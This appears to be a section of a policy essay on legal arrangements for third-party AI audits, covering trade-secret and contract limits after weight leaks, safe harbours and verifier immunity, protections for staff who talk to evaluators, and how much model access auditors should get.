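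Trade-secret law applies to private auditors as well. In the United States, a company can sue anyone who steals a trade secret, or who uses or reveals one in breach of a duty to keep it secret. A court can award damages and order the person to stop. The law protects only information that the company has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, so the company has a legal reason to insist on confidentiality terms even with an auditor it trusts. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

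Contracts set the detailed terms of access. Hurel and colleagues list contractual safeguards alongside technical and procedural ones and recommend access that ends on a fixed date. But contract terms help much less once a model's weights have leaked.

| Legal limit | What it can do before a leak | What it can do after the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Official secrecy | Deter officials and experts from disclosing secrets | Punish the person responsible, if anyone can identify them |
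| Trade-secret law | Deter theft | Stop a known company from using its copy and recover damages, but not reach anonymous copies |
| Data destruction | Leave less for a later thief to find | Nothing about copies that others already hold |
| Breach notice | Give the auditor a reason to watch for intruders | Let the developer cancel logins, look for copies and warn others |
| Expiry | Close the account when the audit ends | Prevent a second theft through that account |
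| Limits on work for rivals | Reduce the spread of know-how | Very little if an outsider stole the weights |

Breach notice is the most useful of these terms after a leak, but its value depends mostly on how quickly it is given. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. But if the auditor's contract allowed 30 days to tell the developer about a break-in, the government could go more than a month without finding out.

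Damages are often worth less than they seem because the evaluator couldn't pay them. If a leaked model cost $1 billion to train, METR couldn't repay a tenth of that even with the roughly $71 million in commitments it reported in August 2026, and a smaller evaluator could repay almost nothing. Requiring insurance would help, but it might price out small groups that already struggle to afford secure test environments. I think contracts are much better suited to protecting notes, passwords and know-how than weights.

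### Protecting the honest auditor

An auditor with a contract has permission to access the system, but an independent researcher often doesn't, and may break a company's terms of use just by trying to make its model misbehave. The company can close the researcher's account or sue. In the United States, accessing a computer without authorisation can be a crime, and copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on protected works.

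Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a researcher who is looking for racial bias rather than a security flaw. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI trustworthiness.

The Code of Practice includes a safe harbour, which is a promise of protection for researchers who follow stated rules. It covers the outside evaluators that signatories give access to after a model's release. Signatories agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, as long as the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The evaluators must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally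 can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Those conditions seem reasonable, but they protect only people the company has given access to its systems. They also need to be precise. Anthropic and Cathedral are still arguing over whether Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug-reporting programme, and a group with less money might not risk such a dispute.

Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to depend on auditors following established best practices, and to avoid creating a "liability gap", in which nobody pays for the harm. The FRONTIER Act may create such a gap because it would make licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses if a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed came true. The only exception is for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

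Verifiers who honestly misjudge a model should have some protection, since few organisations would accept the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity isn't limited to mistakes of judgement. If a verifier carelessly let a thief steal a model's weights, and the thief used the model in an attack that killed 60 people, the verifier might be immune from the victims' claims. Congress could fix this by removing immunity for harm that results from a verifier's poor security.

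This immunity doesn't cover the yearly auditors or independent researchers. It also doesn't seem to protect a verifier from an ordinary claim by the developer that the verifier revealed a trade secret.

### Protecting staff who speak to an auditor

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

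The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public doesn't know what information the researchers shared or what permission they had, so it can't judge which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still send a file the evaluator wasn't supposed to receive. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know what they're allowed to share may tell evaluators as little as possible.

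Whistleblower laws don't fit this situation well, because they mostly protect people who report to an authority. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer. METR isn't among the recipients either law covers, and a routine conversation about a training run may not involve any suspected violation.

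According to Help Net Security, engineers and contractors in Europe can report to the AI Office through an anonymous inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The inbox could help someone who has seen a company mislead an evaluator, but it doesn't authorise them to tell the evaluator directly.

American lawmakers considered stronger protection for AI whistleblowers in 2026. A June draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had a section against retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to personnel, but its sponsors' July summary lists no such section, so employees who spoke to auditors could still worry about being fired for it.

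A law or an audit contract could fix much of this by stating that employees may answer an authorised auditor's questions about anything within the audit's scope, and that the company can't punish them for honest answers. The company could keep a short list of excluded subjects, such as customer data, and require staff to share files only through an approved system. If it then dismissed someone for breaking these rules, the rules would at least have been clear to everyone.

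### A named level or "sufficient" access

A law can specify the access an auditor gets, such as activations and fine-tuning, or it can require whatever access is sufficient for the audit. The EU's "appropriate" standard and the FRONTIER Act's "reasonably necessary" standard take the second approach. The New York bill is closer to naming a specific level of access.

When a law specifies the level of access auditors must get, companies have a harder time refusing it. If the law lists activations, a company can't spend weeks arguing that an auditor doesn't need them. This helps small evaluators most, because they lack the resources for a long dispute. Developers also benefit from knowing in advance what they must provide, because they can build one secure interface and test it thoroughly.

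The best argument against naming a level of access in law is that different audits need different levels. Goyal and colleagues found that catching a developer who fakes its answers takes deeper access than measuring fairness. Requiring full access for every audit would expose secrets for little benefit in fairness audits, while requiring only access to a model's predictions would make audits for faked answers useless. Named levels also go out of date. If a law in 2023 had guaranteed access to every feature of OpenAI's interface, it would have protected the combination of features that Carlini and colleagues used to extract part of OpenAI's models.

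Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open its model could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. A "sufficient" standard allows this only when the substitute works.

It matters who decides what access is sufficient. In the EU, the Commission decides and specifies in each request what the company must provide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would ask for access and the developer would have to grant what is reasonably necessary, but if they disagreed about what that was, the Attorney General might have to go to court. A case could take months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

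Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when an audit is meant to provide more confidence. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommend the second, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible. Under this scheme, an auditor with less access could still publish a report but couldn't claim as much confidence in it.

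A combination would probably work best. The law would require sufficient access, and a regulator would publish a minimum list for each common kind of audit and update it every year. An auditor could ask for more by giving reasons, and the company would have a few days to show that the extra access was unnecessary or offer an equally good substitute. If they still disagreed, the regulator would decide, and the auditor would describe the dispute in its report. The minimum list could still become the most that companies offer, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to judge requests beyond it.
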